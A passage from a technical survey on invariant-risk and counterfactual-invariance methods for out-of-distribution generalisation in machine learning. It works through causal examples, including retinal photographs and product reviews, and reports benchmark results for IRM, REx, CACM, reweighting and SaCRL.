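This predictor is right for 98.3% of patients. A predictor based on a genuine medical sign that averages 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, with the same noise, is right for 84.1%. The IRM objective therefore favours using the sum. But in a new hospital where the averages for ill patients are −2 and −1, a predictor based on the sum alone is right for only 1.7%.

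Training on a third hospital as well, where ill patients average 1 for both brightness and tint, would solve the problem. The sum averages 2 there, and no other weighting of the two features gives the same predictor in all three hospitals.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general rule for linear representations with Gaussian features. If there are more domains than non-invariant features, then under mild conditions no useful solution uses those features. Otherwise, if the domains' averages are linearly independent, some solution uses non-invariant features and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. The theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* also gives a sufficient number of domains, but this number grows with the dimension of the whole input, and the paper has no result for fewer domains. Photographs probably have far more than five non-invariant features, so the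 five hospitals in the WILDS tumour dataset would be too few by Rosenfeld and colleagues' rule.

With non-linear representations, even many training domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that uses only invariant features for inputs close to the training data and all features everywhere else. With 100 non-invariant features, the resulting predictor can match the ideal one on all but about 4 in a million training examples, so its IRMv1 penalty is almost zero. In a domain far from all the training domains, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the non-invariant features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it is wrong at least about 97% of the time.

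This result proves that such an encoder exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Experiments on Colored MNIST can't show whether it would, because both colours appear in every training domain and the test images contain no new ones. Still, the result means that a tiny penalty on the training domains is weak evidence that a flexible network will perform well on data far from those domains.

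### When label frequencies change

Wang and Veitch broke the two-signal version of Colored MNIST in another way, by varying the share of positive labels from 10% to 90% across four training domains while keeping shape at 75% agreement with the label. In the test domain, half the labels were positive and colour agreed with the label 10% of the time.

Shape no longer satisfies predictor invariance, because when it indicates a positive label, the label is positive 25% of the time in the domain with the fewest positive labels and 96% in the domain with the most. IRMv1 learned to predict a positive label only when shape and colour both indicated one. This rule is right on 42.5% of the test examples.

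Wang and Veitch propose generalised IRM (g-IRM), which gives each example the weight

P₀(Y) / P(Y in its own domain),

where P₀ is a fixed reference distribution, such as equal numbers in each class. After this rebalancing, the model ignored colour almost completely and reached the optimal 75%.

But rebalancing can also destroy an invariant relation. In the second experiment, shape determines the label with 25% noise, so domains differ in label frequency because they differ in how often each shape appears. A given shape has the same chance of a positive label in every domain, and ordinary IRMv1 works. Rebalancing the classes makes shape agree with the label 61% of the time in two domains and 72% in the other two, so the relation is no longer stable. g-IRM learned to output 0 for everything.

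Wang and Veitch report that researchers who use IRM often rebalance labels without mentioning it. Rebalancing can determine whether IRM works, so an IRM result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the labels were rebalanced.

### Comparing losses instead of gradients

Risk extrapolation (REx), by David Krueger and colleagues, penalises differences in loss between domains. The simpler version is

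minimise  average loss + λ × variance of the losses across domains.

This solves Kamath and colleagues' example. The shape-only predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both training domains, while the false solution has losses of 0.15 and 0.17, so a large enough λ excludes the false solution.

The other version of REx minimises the largest weighted sum of the losses, where the weights add up to 1 but can be negative. If two domains have losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and no weight may be below −1, the largest sum is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.6. This represents the loss in a hypothetical domain that differs from the first in the same direction as the second, but by twice as much.

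REx can also help choose between invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which two features each satisfy predictor invariance, but only the first gives the same loss in every domain. IRM chooses the second if it does better in the training domains, even if it does worse elsewhere. REx favours the first because it penalises differences in loss.

The weakness of REx is that a good predictor's loss can legitimately differ between domains. In the regression example, the correct predictor has a squared error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem when the distribution of the invariant features differs between domains. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.5 on smokers and 0.1 on non-smokers in every hospital. If 20% of patients smoke in one hospital and 60% in another, its average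 losses are 0.18 and 0.34, and REx penalises the difference.

Their solution weights each patient by how common similar patients are in the other hospital. The weighted loss is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.092 in the first hospital and the same in the second. The weights must depend only on the invariant features, which the developer doesn't know in advance, so Wong and colleagues estimate the weights and the model together. They prove that exact weighted invariance removes spurious features in linear regression, but the proof still requires more domains than spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their own results to penalties on the variance of the loss, which means that REx also needs many domains.

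### Other repairs to IRM

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes MRI, the "reciprocal twin" of IRM. IRM keeps the average label for each prediction constant across domains, while MRI keeps the average prediction for each label constant. MRI is therefore closely related to conditional invariance.

The paper compares IRMv1 and MRI on four tasks, including two versions of Colored MNIST. Adding IRMv1's penalty directly to the loss gave a cross-entropy of 0.69 on all three classification tasks, in both training and testing. A model that gives every example a 50% chance has the same loss, so the penalty had removed all the useful information. A different optimisation method reduced IRMv1's test loss to 0.47 on the easier version of Colored MNIST, compared with 0.29 for MRI and 0.24 for an oracle. On the harder version, IRMv1 stayed at 0.69 while MRI reached 0.64.

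In 2021, Kartik Ahuja and colleagues proposed combining IRM with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the features carry. This discourages the model from using a spurious feature that only repeats what the invariant features already provide, because that feature would use up part of the limit without improving predictions. The bottleneck can't remove a spurious feature that adds useful information in every training domain, as the sum of brightness and tint did.

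Large networks create a further problem for IRMv1. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training loss is at most δ, the squared derivative that IRMv1 penalises is at most a constant times δ in every domain. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses.

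They propose squaring the derivative for each example before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. This also makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, so they can extrapolate it to imagined domains, as REx does with losses. One of their two penalties takes the worst extrapolated combination, and the other adds the variance across domains. They report better accuracy than existing IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets.

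Squaring each example's derivative before averaging causes a problem when labels are noisy. On Colored MNIST with squared loss, the ideal shape-only predictor outputs ±0.5. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero, but its average squared derivative is 0.19 because no prediction exactly matches its label. The new penalties therefore push even this predictor's outputs towards zero. They also vanish if the network fits every training label exactly, so they don't fully solve the problem that motivated them.

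### IRM on shortcuts in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 on text classifiers with three kinds of shortcut. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on top. ERM and IRMv1 therefore had the same features and the same number of adjustable weights.

For the first kind of shortcut, the researchers inserted a word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. The second kind came from a hidden common cause of the label and the inserted feature. The third came from selection, as the researchers kept mostly texts in which an existing feature agreed with the label. They reversed the shortcut at test time. The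 three tasks were to predict whether a book review was helpful, the topic of a news article and the genre of a film.

The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRMv1.

| Shortcut | Amazon book reviews | AG News topics | IMDB genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by the label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

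IRMv1 did better in all nine cases. On data like the training data, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points because it gave up a useful shortcut. Even a small difference in the shortcut's strength between the training domains often led IRMv1 to start discarding it, and larger differences generally helped more.

The results for a hidden common cause are less certain than the table suggests. In a separate search over values of λ, Grunenwald and colleagues report that ERM was more accurate than IRMv1 with this kind of shortcut for every task, noise level and λ they tried. They also chose λ = 100 using accuracy under the reversed shortcut, which a developer without test data couldn't measure.

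They then tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the profession's stereotype 99% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, then reversed the association for testing. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies, where ERM had relied more on gender. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRMv1 reached only 47.1%, compared with 8.4% for ERM.

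The last test added actors' names to film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. When the name was misleading, IRMv1 with λ = 100 was right 67.1% of the time, against 57.4% for ERM. On unaltered reviews, IRMv1 was right 71.6% of the time, against 75.9% for ERM. With λ = 10, its accuracy over all the test conditions was slightly higher than ERM's, but it remained much more sensitive to the names than with λ = 100.

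These conditions suit IRM unusually well. The classifier is linear, the researchers know which shortcut varies between the domains, and the main experiments keep the classes balanced, which avoids the failure that Wang and Veitch found. Grunenwald and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Yana Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the domains were naturally occurring genres of text, and more when the researchers constructed domains that differed in how common a known bias was.

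## Which penalty fits which causal structure

The choice between marginal, conditional and predictor invariance depends on causal facts such as whether the label determines the shape or the shape determines the label. Wang and Veitch ran an experiment on each case, and rebalancing the labels made IRM work in the first but made it fail in the second.

### Counterfactual invariance

Developers often test a text classifier by editing something that shouldn't matter. If changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" changes the predicted sentiment of a restaurant review, something is wrong. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this kind of stress test into a definition. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the nuisance factor Z had taken the value z, with everything else held fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually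 invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

apart from exceptions with probability zero.

The definition compares two versions of the same example, such as a photograph of an eye in a bright room and the photograph the nurse would have taken of the same eye in a dark one. Usually only one of the two exists, so a developer can't put the condition directly into a training loss. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences of the condition, which they call signatures. A developer can check these in ordinary data, even from a single domain, if Z was recorded.

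The signature depends on the direction of cause and on why Y and Z are associated:

- If the label causes the input, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
- If the input causes the label, and Y and Z share a hidden common cause, f(X) ⊥ Z.
- If the input causes the label, and the association comes from selection, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. (This case also requires that Z and the part of X it doesn't affect together contain everything X says about Y.)

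Predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review is an example of the first case, because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. Let Z be the film's genre. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to every film they see, praise will be more common in reviews of romantic comedies, but only because high ratings are more common there. Among reviews with the same rating, praise that doesn't depend on genre is equally common in every genre, which is the conditional signature.

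For the second case, suppose the label is whether readers voted a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. People who shop for books may be more upbeat than people who shop for clothes, which makes their reviews more positive and their votes more generous. How informative a review is doesn't depend on their mood, so a predictor based on informativeness satisfies the marginal signature.

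A model that predicts helpfulness from informativeness alone can fail the conditional independence requirement, even though editing a review's sentiment would never change its prediction. Suppose half the reviews are informative, half come from upbeat categories, and the two are unrelated. Reviews in upbeat categories are positive, and readers there vote every review helpful. Reviews in the other categories are negative, and readers there vote only the informative ones helpful. Among reviews voted helpful, all the negative ones are then informative, but only half of the positive ones are. A class-wise penalty would therefore push the model away from using informativeness.

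Selection reverses this. If votes and sentiment affect which reviews enter the dataset, informative reviews can become more common among the positive ones, because informativeness is related to votes. Among reviews with the same votes, selection depends only on sentiment, so it can't link informativeness to sentiment.

Counterfactual invariance also helps with domain shift. Veitch and colleagues consider new domains where the non-causal association between Y and Z changes but the label frequencies and causal relations do not. Under their conditions, among counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss in the new domain. For anti-causal data, this holds because the error rate within each class stays fixed, as it does under generalised label shift. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in where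 data comes from, applies this argument to data sources.

### Why a signature is not enough

A predictor can satisfy a signature perfectly and still fail the stress test. Suppose a model flags 30% of patients in bright rooms and would flag 30% of the same patients in dark rooms. Its predictions are independent of lighting, but if the two flagged groups have no patients in common, changing the lighting changes the prediction for 60% of patients.

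Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that this problem is general. For a predictor with two possible outputs, no set of independence conditions limits how often the prediction would change. They also show that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost never be one of them.

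Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all discrete causal models, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that Z doesn't affect. If Z is lighting and it affects every pixel, only constant predictors are invariant in these models. They also give an exception. Let X be 0 or 1 when Z = 0, and 2 or 3 when Z = 1, with the same coin toss deciding between the lower and the higher number. Changing Z always changes X, but it never changes whether X is odd or even.

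The measure-zero objection is weaker than it sounds, because real causal models aren't drawn at random. Brightening a photograph changes every pixel but not the pattern of blood vessels, much as changing Z doesn't affect whether a number is odd or even. The result about independence is harder to dismiss. Perturbing the inputs is the only direct way to check whether training with a penalty produces invariant predictors in practice.

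### Observing only the domain

Developers rarely record Z, so Wang and Veitch ask how to use the domain E instead. E can't simply replace Z in the definition of counterfactual invariance. If E is the website a review came from and Z is the review's sentiment, a good predictor's output shouldn't change when the sentiment is edited, but it needn't be counterfactually invariant to the website.

They assume that domains differ only in the hidden common cause of Y and Z, which allows three families of causal diagram. Counterfactually invariant features satisfy a different condition on E in each family.

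| Structure | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Disease changes the retinal photograph | Conditional invariance |
| Confounded outcome | Review text causes helpfulness votes, which readers' mood also affects | Marginal invariance |
| Confounded descendant | Medical tests reflect both causes and effects of a disease, and the causes vary in frequency | Predictor invariance |

In the last two structures, the useful features cause the label, but the hidden common cause acts in different places. In the confounded-outcome structure, it affects the label directly, so P(Y given φ(X)) changes between domains. In the confounded-descendant structure, it affects the label only through the features, so the frequency of the features changes but their relation to the label doesn't. Knowing that the input causes the label is therefore not enough to choose a penalty.

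The guarantees also differ between structures. In confounded-descendant problems, the best predictor on the invariant features is the same in every domain. In anti-causal problems, the best predictor's loss can rise only in proportion to changes in the label frequencies. Confounded-outcome problems have no guarantee without further assumptions, because the hidden cause could change the relation between features and label in any way.

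### One feature under three structures

A small example shows the harm of choosing the wrong penalty. A model sees one binary feature S, such as whether a photograph shows a lesion, and trains on equal amounts of data from domains A and B.

1. S causes Y. P(S=1) is 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. In both domains P(Y=1 given S) is 0.9 when S = 1 and 0.1 when S = 0.
2. Y causes S. P(Y=1) is 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. In both domains P(S=1 given Y) is 0.9 when Y = 1 and 0.1 when Y = 0.
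3. S causes Y, and so does something hidden. P(S=1) is 0.5 in both domains. P(Y=1 given S) is 0.9 and 0.3 in A for S = 1 and S = 0, and 0.7 and 0.1 in B.

Each column of the table corresponds to one kind of invariance. The entries are the values in A and then B.

| Case | P(S=1): marginal | P(S=1 given Y=1): conditional | P(Y=1 given S=1): predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.97 | 0.90, 0.90 |
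| 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.69, 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.88 | 0.90, 0.70 |

The only invariance that permits S is predictor invariance in case 1, conditional invariance in case 2, and marginal invariance in case 3.

Adding noise to S doesn't prevent the harm from a wrong constraint, just as it didn't in the haemorrhage example. In case 1, a noisy version of S satisfies marginal invariance only if it carries no information about S. Predicting Y from S gives an error of 10%, but without S the model can only guess, and its error is 50% because half of the pooled labels are 1.

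In cases 2 and 3, no function of S, not even a constant, satisfies predictor invariance, because the label frequencies differ between domains. This agrees with Wang and Veitch's remark that typically no representation satisfies the IRM constraint in anti-causal and confounded-outcome problems.

The pooled data is identical in cases 1 and 2. S and Y are both 1 in 45% of examples, both 0 in another 45%, and different in the remaining 10%. ERM would therefore learn the same predictor in both cases, and a developer would have to compare the domains to decide which penalty to add.

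Case 3 works because the hidden cause is additive. It raises the chance that Y = 1 by 0.1 in A and lowers it by 0.1 in B, whatever S is, so predicting Y from S is wrong 20% of the time in both domains. Suppose a third domain also has P(S=1) = 0.5, but P(Y=1 given S) is 0.1 when S = 1 and 0.7 when S = 0. Marginal invariance still holds, but the predictor is wrong 80% of the time. Veitch and colleagues assume additivity in their theorem to exclude such cases.

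Wang and Veitch also warn that the wrong penalty can make a model depend more on the nuisance factor. Suppose that in case 2, all photographs from domain A are dark and all those from B are bright. Brightness does not help to read the lesion, but it lets the encoder meet a marginal constraint without giving up S entirely. In dark photographs, the encoder can output 1 for every patient with the lesion and for a random 32% of the others. In bright ones, it can output 0 for every patient without the lesion and for a random 32% of those with it. Half of the outputs are then 1 in both domains, so the penalty is zero, and the error is about 33% instead of the 50% of a constant encoder. Training with a large λ would favour this encoder over the constant one, although its predictions now depend on the lighting.

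With only S available, ERM does as well as the right penalty in all three cases. A penalty can improve on ERM only if the input also contains a spurious feature for it to remove, as in the following experiments.

### Tests on product reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested both signatures by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with an MMD penalty on its predictions. The marginal penalty compares predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1, and the conditional penalty compares them within each class. They trained models with λ between 0 and 128.

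The first test used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with the star rating as the label. The researchers added a meaningless suffix, chosen by a coin toss Z, to common words such as "the", then selected reviews so that Z agreed with the label only 30% of the time. Reviewers write the text to explain the rating, so the data is anti-causal and the conditional penalty is the right one. Because the suffix was artificial, the researchers could swap it in any review and see whether the prediction changed.

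The conditional penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty got no lower than 2.8%, and accuracy was very poor when it was made strong enough to match the conditional penalty on invariance. This loss of accuracy follows from the training data, where 30% of reviews with Z = 1 are positive, against 70% of those with Z = 0. Even a model that could predict every rating correctly would have to get at least 20% of reviews wrong to give the two groups the same share of positive predictions.

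The next test used real review wording, with Z as the sentiment indicated by the star rating. The label was whether the review had enough helpful votes in the causal version, and whether the product had "Clothing" as a category tag in the anti-causal version. The stress test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap in both versions, but the marginal penalty made them more sensitive on the anti-causal data.

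A likely explanation is the one in the brightness example. When sentiment and label are associated, predictions that follow the label differ on average between positive and negative reviews. To remove that difference, the model has to detect the sentiment and compensate for it.

Veitch and colleagues then varied the strength of the association in the test data. Models without a penalty lost accuracy quickly as the strength moved away from its training value, and in the causal version they did worse than chance when the association was strongly reversed. The matching penalty gave the best worst-case accuracy in both versions, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training data. The researchers created these associations artificially, by selecting reviews in the anti-causal version and by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews in the causal version.

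The association in their last dataset, MNLI, arose naturally. Each example is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The data is anti-causal because annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, and they often used words like "not" when writing contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every input.

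### Several nuisance factors at once

Real datasets often have more than one nuisance factor, and each can be related to the label differently. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) distinguish factors that are independent of the label, are caused by it, share a hidden cause with it, or are linked to it by selection. They prove that no single independence constraint is valid for all four types. A method that always applies the same constraint must therefore fail on some datasets, including some with only one nuisance factor.

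In causally adaptive constraint minimisation (CACM), the developer states how each recorded factor relates to the label, and the method adds a separate MMD penalty for each factor. A factor independent of the label gets a marginal penalty, and a factor that the label causes gets a penalty within each class in each domain.

They tested it on digits that vary in colour and rotation, and on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys taken under different lighting and from different camera angles. Colour and lighting depended on the label, while rotation and angle did not. The table gives percentage accuracy on an unseen domain.

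| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both | Lighting | Angle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 | 65.5 | 78.6 | 64.0 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 | 66.7 | 75.7 | 61.7 |
| Marginal MMD | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 62.5 |
| Class-wise MMD | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 | 65.8 | 76.9 | 61.0 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 69.6 |

CACM also did best on Waterbirds, where a photograph's background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. Its accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was 84.5%, against 78.5% for the next-best method. When weather was added as a second nuisance factor, CACM reached 70.5%, against 64.7%. But on digits with both shifts, its accuracy was 54.1%, only slightly better than guessing between two classes.

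Much of CACM's advantage comes from the developer having recorded each digit's colour, which lets CACM compare colours, while class-wise MMD compares domains. The two methods use nearly the same formula on the colour task, but class-wise MMD reaches 29.4% accuracy and CACM reaches 70.4%. The relationship between colour and label differs only modestly across the training domains of Colored MNIST, so equalising the domains removes little of colour's influence. All methods also benefited from a validation set that resembled the test domain.

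Kaur and colleagues tested four versions of the constraint on the lighting task, all using the recorded lighting, to isolate the constraint's effect. Accuracy was 72.7% with a marginal constraint, 76.2% with a constraint within each domain, 79.7% within each class, and 85.4% within each class and domain. Conditioning on both worked best because the domains contained different toys, so even the genuine features were distributed differently in each. On digits, where every domain draws from the same images, conditioning on domain as well as class raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

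Kaur and colleagues conclude that wrong constraints hurt, which is true relative to the right one. But even the worst of the four beat ERM's 65.5%, so with well-chosen λ a mismatched penalty on a recorded nuisance factor can still be better than none. It is riskier, though, because accuracy with the wrong constraint fell below 40% as λ increased, while the right constraint wasn't sensitive in this way.

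### Reweighting before the penalty

Conditional penalties need enough examples of each class in a batch. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid this for anti-causal data by first removing the association between Y and Z. They give each example the weight

P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z).

In the weighted data, Y and Z are independent. Features that depend on the input only through the label's effect on it are therefore independent of Z both within each class and overall, so a marginal penalty becomes correct.

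One test of the weighted penalty was detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The training data were selected so that 90% of the women, 10% of the men and 30% of patients overall had pneumonia. Even a perfect diagnosis would therefore incur an unweighted marginal penalty. The weighting formula gives a woman without pneumonia a weight of 7 and a woman with it a weight of 1/3. After weighting, 30% of each sex has pneumonia, and the penalty no longer conflicts with a correct diagnosis.

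The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. In the shifted test data, half of each sex had pneumonia.

| Method | Shifted data | Data like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Marginal MMD only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional MMD | 0.71 | 0.73 |
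| Weights and marginal MMD | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Weighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, but it makes training noisy because a few rare examples get large weights. The MMD penalty reduces that noise. Makar and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the penalty limits how much weight the model can put on the direction in which the two groups' average inputs differ. The best predictor doesn't need that direction, so the limit doesn't rule it out. On their version of Waterbirds, the penalty helped even when bird and background were unrelated in training.

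The conditional penalty also fits the causal diagram, but it did worse, so a causally justified penalty isn't necessarily the best one to train with. Makar and colleagues suspect that splitting small batches by class made the conditional penalty's estimates unstable, and further experiments support this.

Their weights differ from those in g-IRM, which balance only the label. They require a record of the nuisance factor for each training example and assume that its association with the label is entirely non-causal.

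### When the structure is unknown

All this advice depends on the developer knowing the causal structure. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) argues that developers typically lack this knowledge, and that partial knowledge leaves a set of candidate invariant models instead of one. Jalaldoust (2026) argues in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* that existing methods fail to consistently beat ERM partly because the structures they assume do not match what real problems require.

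Knowing part of the structure can also mislead. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that developers often observe only some causes of the label. If the unobserved causes vary between domains, the relation between the observed causes and the label varies too, even though the mechanism is constant. Case 3 differs from case 1 in this way. Someone who knew that S causes Y and didn't suspect a hidden cause would choose predictor invariance in both cases, and would lose S as a predictor in case 3.

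Kaur and colleagues show that data can sometimes reveal how a nuisance factor is related to the label. A developer can always test whether the two are independent. To distinguish between the other relations, all factors must be recorded, those associated with the label must all be of the same type, and the genuine features must have the same distribution in every domain. Otherwise someone has to specify the relation, which Kaur and colleagues argue is easier than drawing a full causal diagram.

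Data augmentation doesn't require the developer to know which causal structure applies. In the retinal example, a developer can brighten and darken each training photograph and require the features to stay the same. Wang and Veitch prove that this recovers the best counterfactually invariant predictor under all three structures, provided the alterations cover every possible setting of Z and never change anything that matters for the label. Few developers can do this, because they don't know all the nuisance factors. Some alterations are also harmful, since changing a bird's colour can turn it into another species. But even an incomplete set of harmless alterations brings the model closer to counterfactual invariance.

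Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the structure during training. Their method, SaCRL, uses HSIC to measure how far the current features violate each of the three invariances. It gives invariance k a weight proportional to exp(−βVₖ), where Vₖ is the measured violation, so the invariance with the smallest violation has the most influence on the next update. With violations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the first invariance gets 38% of the weight when β = 1 and over 99.9% when β = 50. β starts small and increases during training, which prevents the method from committing to one invariance early on the basis of noisy estimates.

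The method assumes that useful features can satisfy the right invariance but not the wrong ones. That holds in the three cases above, where each row of the table has exactly one pair of equal values. The method still relies on the prediction loss to rule out constant features, and it needs domains that differ enough for violations of the wrong invariances to be detectable. Behnam and Wang found it reliable with three or more training domains and unstable with two.

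On synthetic data from the three structures, SaCRL identified the right one in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples. On five harder benchmarks based on published causal networks, none of them anti-causal, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs.

The results on images are less convincing. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL averaged 45.2% in the test domain, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM, but all three scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. SaCRL selected conditional invariance, which Behnam and Wang consider the correct choice, in 92% of runs. However, CIRCE applies conditional invariance from the start and scored 10.3%. Choosing the right invariance therefore can't explain SaCRL's lead by itself, and some of the lead may come from other parts of the method, such as its emphasis on the training domains with the highest loss.

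Behnam and Wang also applied SaCRL to PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. SaCRL selected predictor invariance when the photographs or cartoons were held out, and conditional invariance when the paintings or sketches were. Statistical tests rejected all three invariances in every split, so they describe the selected structure only as the closest of the three. On PACS and two similar benchmarks, SaCRL's average accuracy was 2.1 to 4.4 points higher than ERM's. For those comparisons, they used a frozen image network and chose λ by accuracy on the test domains. When they fine-tuned the whole network with photographs held out, SaCRL scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%.

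## Useful information that invariance removes

A penalty that matches the causal structure can still remove features that would help in every domain. Veitch and colleagues prove that this loss can occur even with perfect counterfactual invariance.

### Features that the nuisance factor affects

A counterfactually invariant predictor has to discard every feature that the nuisance factor Z affects, even one that genuinely bears on the label.

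Suppose the label is whether readers find a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. A very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Had the same person been less enthusiastic, the review would have been shorter, so a counterfactually invariant predictor can't use the extra length, even if readers on every website value detail. (Swapping "great" for "bad", as in the usual stress test, doesn't change the length and so wouldn't reveal this conflict.)

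Theorem 4.4 in their paper concerns domains that differ only in the non-causal association between Y and Z. The best counterfactually invariant predictor doesn't always have the lowest worst-case loss over these domains. In their anti-causal counterexample, adapted here to the retinal photographs, a lesion is visible only if the patient is ill and the room is dark. Brightening the room would hide the lesion, so a counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore it and, with no other evidence, gives every patient the same probability of illness.

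But a visible lesion always means illness, whatever a clinic's lighting habits. If half the patients are ill, a model can output 100% when the lesion is visible and 50% otherwise. Its cross-entropy loss is zero for patients with a visible lesion and equal to the constant predictor's for everyone else, so its average loss is no higher than the constant predictor's in any clinic.

Invariance doesn't worsen worst-case performance if two conditions hold in addition to those of the earlier theorem on domain shift. First, the association between Y and Z must be purely spurious, meaning that Z and the features it doesn't affect contain all the information the input has about the label. The meaningless suffixes in the review experiment should meet this condition, but the lesion doesn't, because in a dark room it reveals the diagnosis. Second, there must be overlap, meaning that every value of Z in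 the data occurs with at least two different labels.

The proof shows how a predictor that exploits Z can fail. If it beats the invariant predictor in training, it must do better on some combinations of Z and label, such as ill patients in bright rooms. Because of overlap, there are also healthy patients in bright rooms. In a clinic that admitted mostly those patients, the association would reverse and the predictor would do worse than the invariant one.

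The penalties can also remove more than counterfactual invariance requires. Suppose older patients have smaller pupils, which darken the photograph, and more severe lesions. Among ill patients, severity and brightness are then associated, although neither affects the other. A class-wise penalty would make the model rely less on severity. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is too conservative in cases like this.

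### More domains, more constraints

A paper from June 2026, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, considers what happens to the useful information as the number of training domains grows. It gives each representation the score

I(φ(X); Y) − λ × (sum over pairs of domains of I(φ(X); E | Y)),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The proof has three steps:

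1. Each term in the sum is at least zero. It equals zero exactly when conditional invariance holds between the two domains.
2. Adding a domain adds terms to the sum, so no representation's score can rise, and neither can the best score.
3. If the best representation is exactly invariant both before and after the addition, its penalty is zero and its score is just its information about the label. That information therefore can't rise.

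The theorem assumes that an exactly invariant optimum exists for every set of domains, and it measures label information on one fixed population. If the population were instead the pooled training data, a new domain could make the label frequencies more balanced, which could increase the information. The theorem proves only that information can't increase as domains are added, so it may stay the same. Extra domains also help expose spurious features, which is why Rosenfeld and colleagues' results for IRM require so many of them.

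The paper illustrates the loss with four domains, a balanced label and two features, X₁ and X₂, all taking the values +1 and −1. In domains 1 and 2, X₁ equals the label and X₂ is random. In domains 3 and 4, X₂ equals the label and X₁ is random. The paper argues that a globally invariant representation must suppress at least one of the features, but the sum X₁ + X₂ retains some information from both. In every domain, the sum is equally likely to be 2 or 0 when the label is +1, and equally likely to be −2 or 0 when the label is −1. Conditional invariance therefore holds, and a predictor based on the sum is right 75% of the time.

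A predictor given the domain could be right every time, so the invariant representation loses some useful information. But if the four domains are equally common, no predictor that uses only X₁ and X₂ can exceed 75% accuracy, because when the features disagree, either could be correct. Features that work in only some domains help here only if something else in the input, such as a drawing style, indicates which domains the input resembles.

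The supporting experiment uses coloured digits rotated by different angles. The number of training domains increases from 3 to 17, while the total number of training images stays fixed. In the test domain, the digits are upright and colour is unrelated to the label. As in Colored MNIST, a model that recognised every digit correctly would score about 75%. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for CORAL, which matches feature covariances, and for MESSI, the paper's proposed method.

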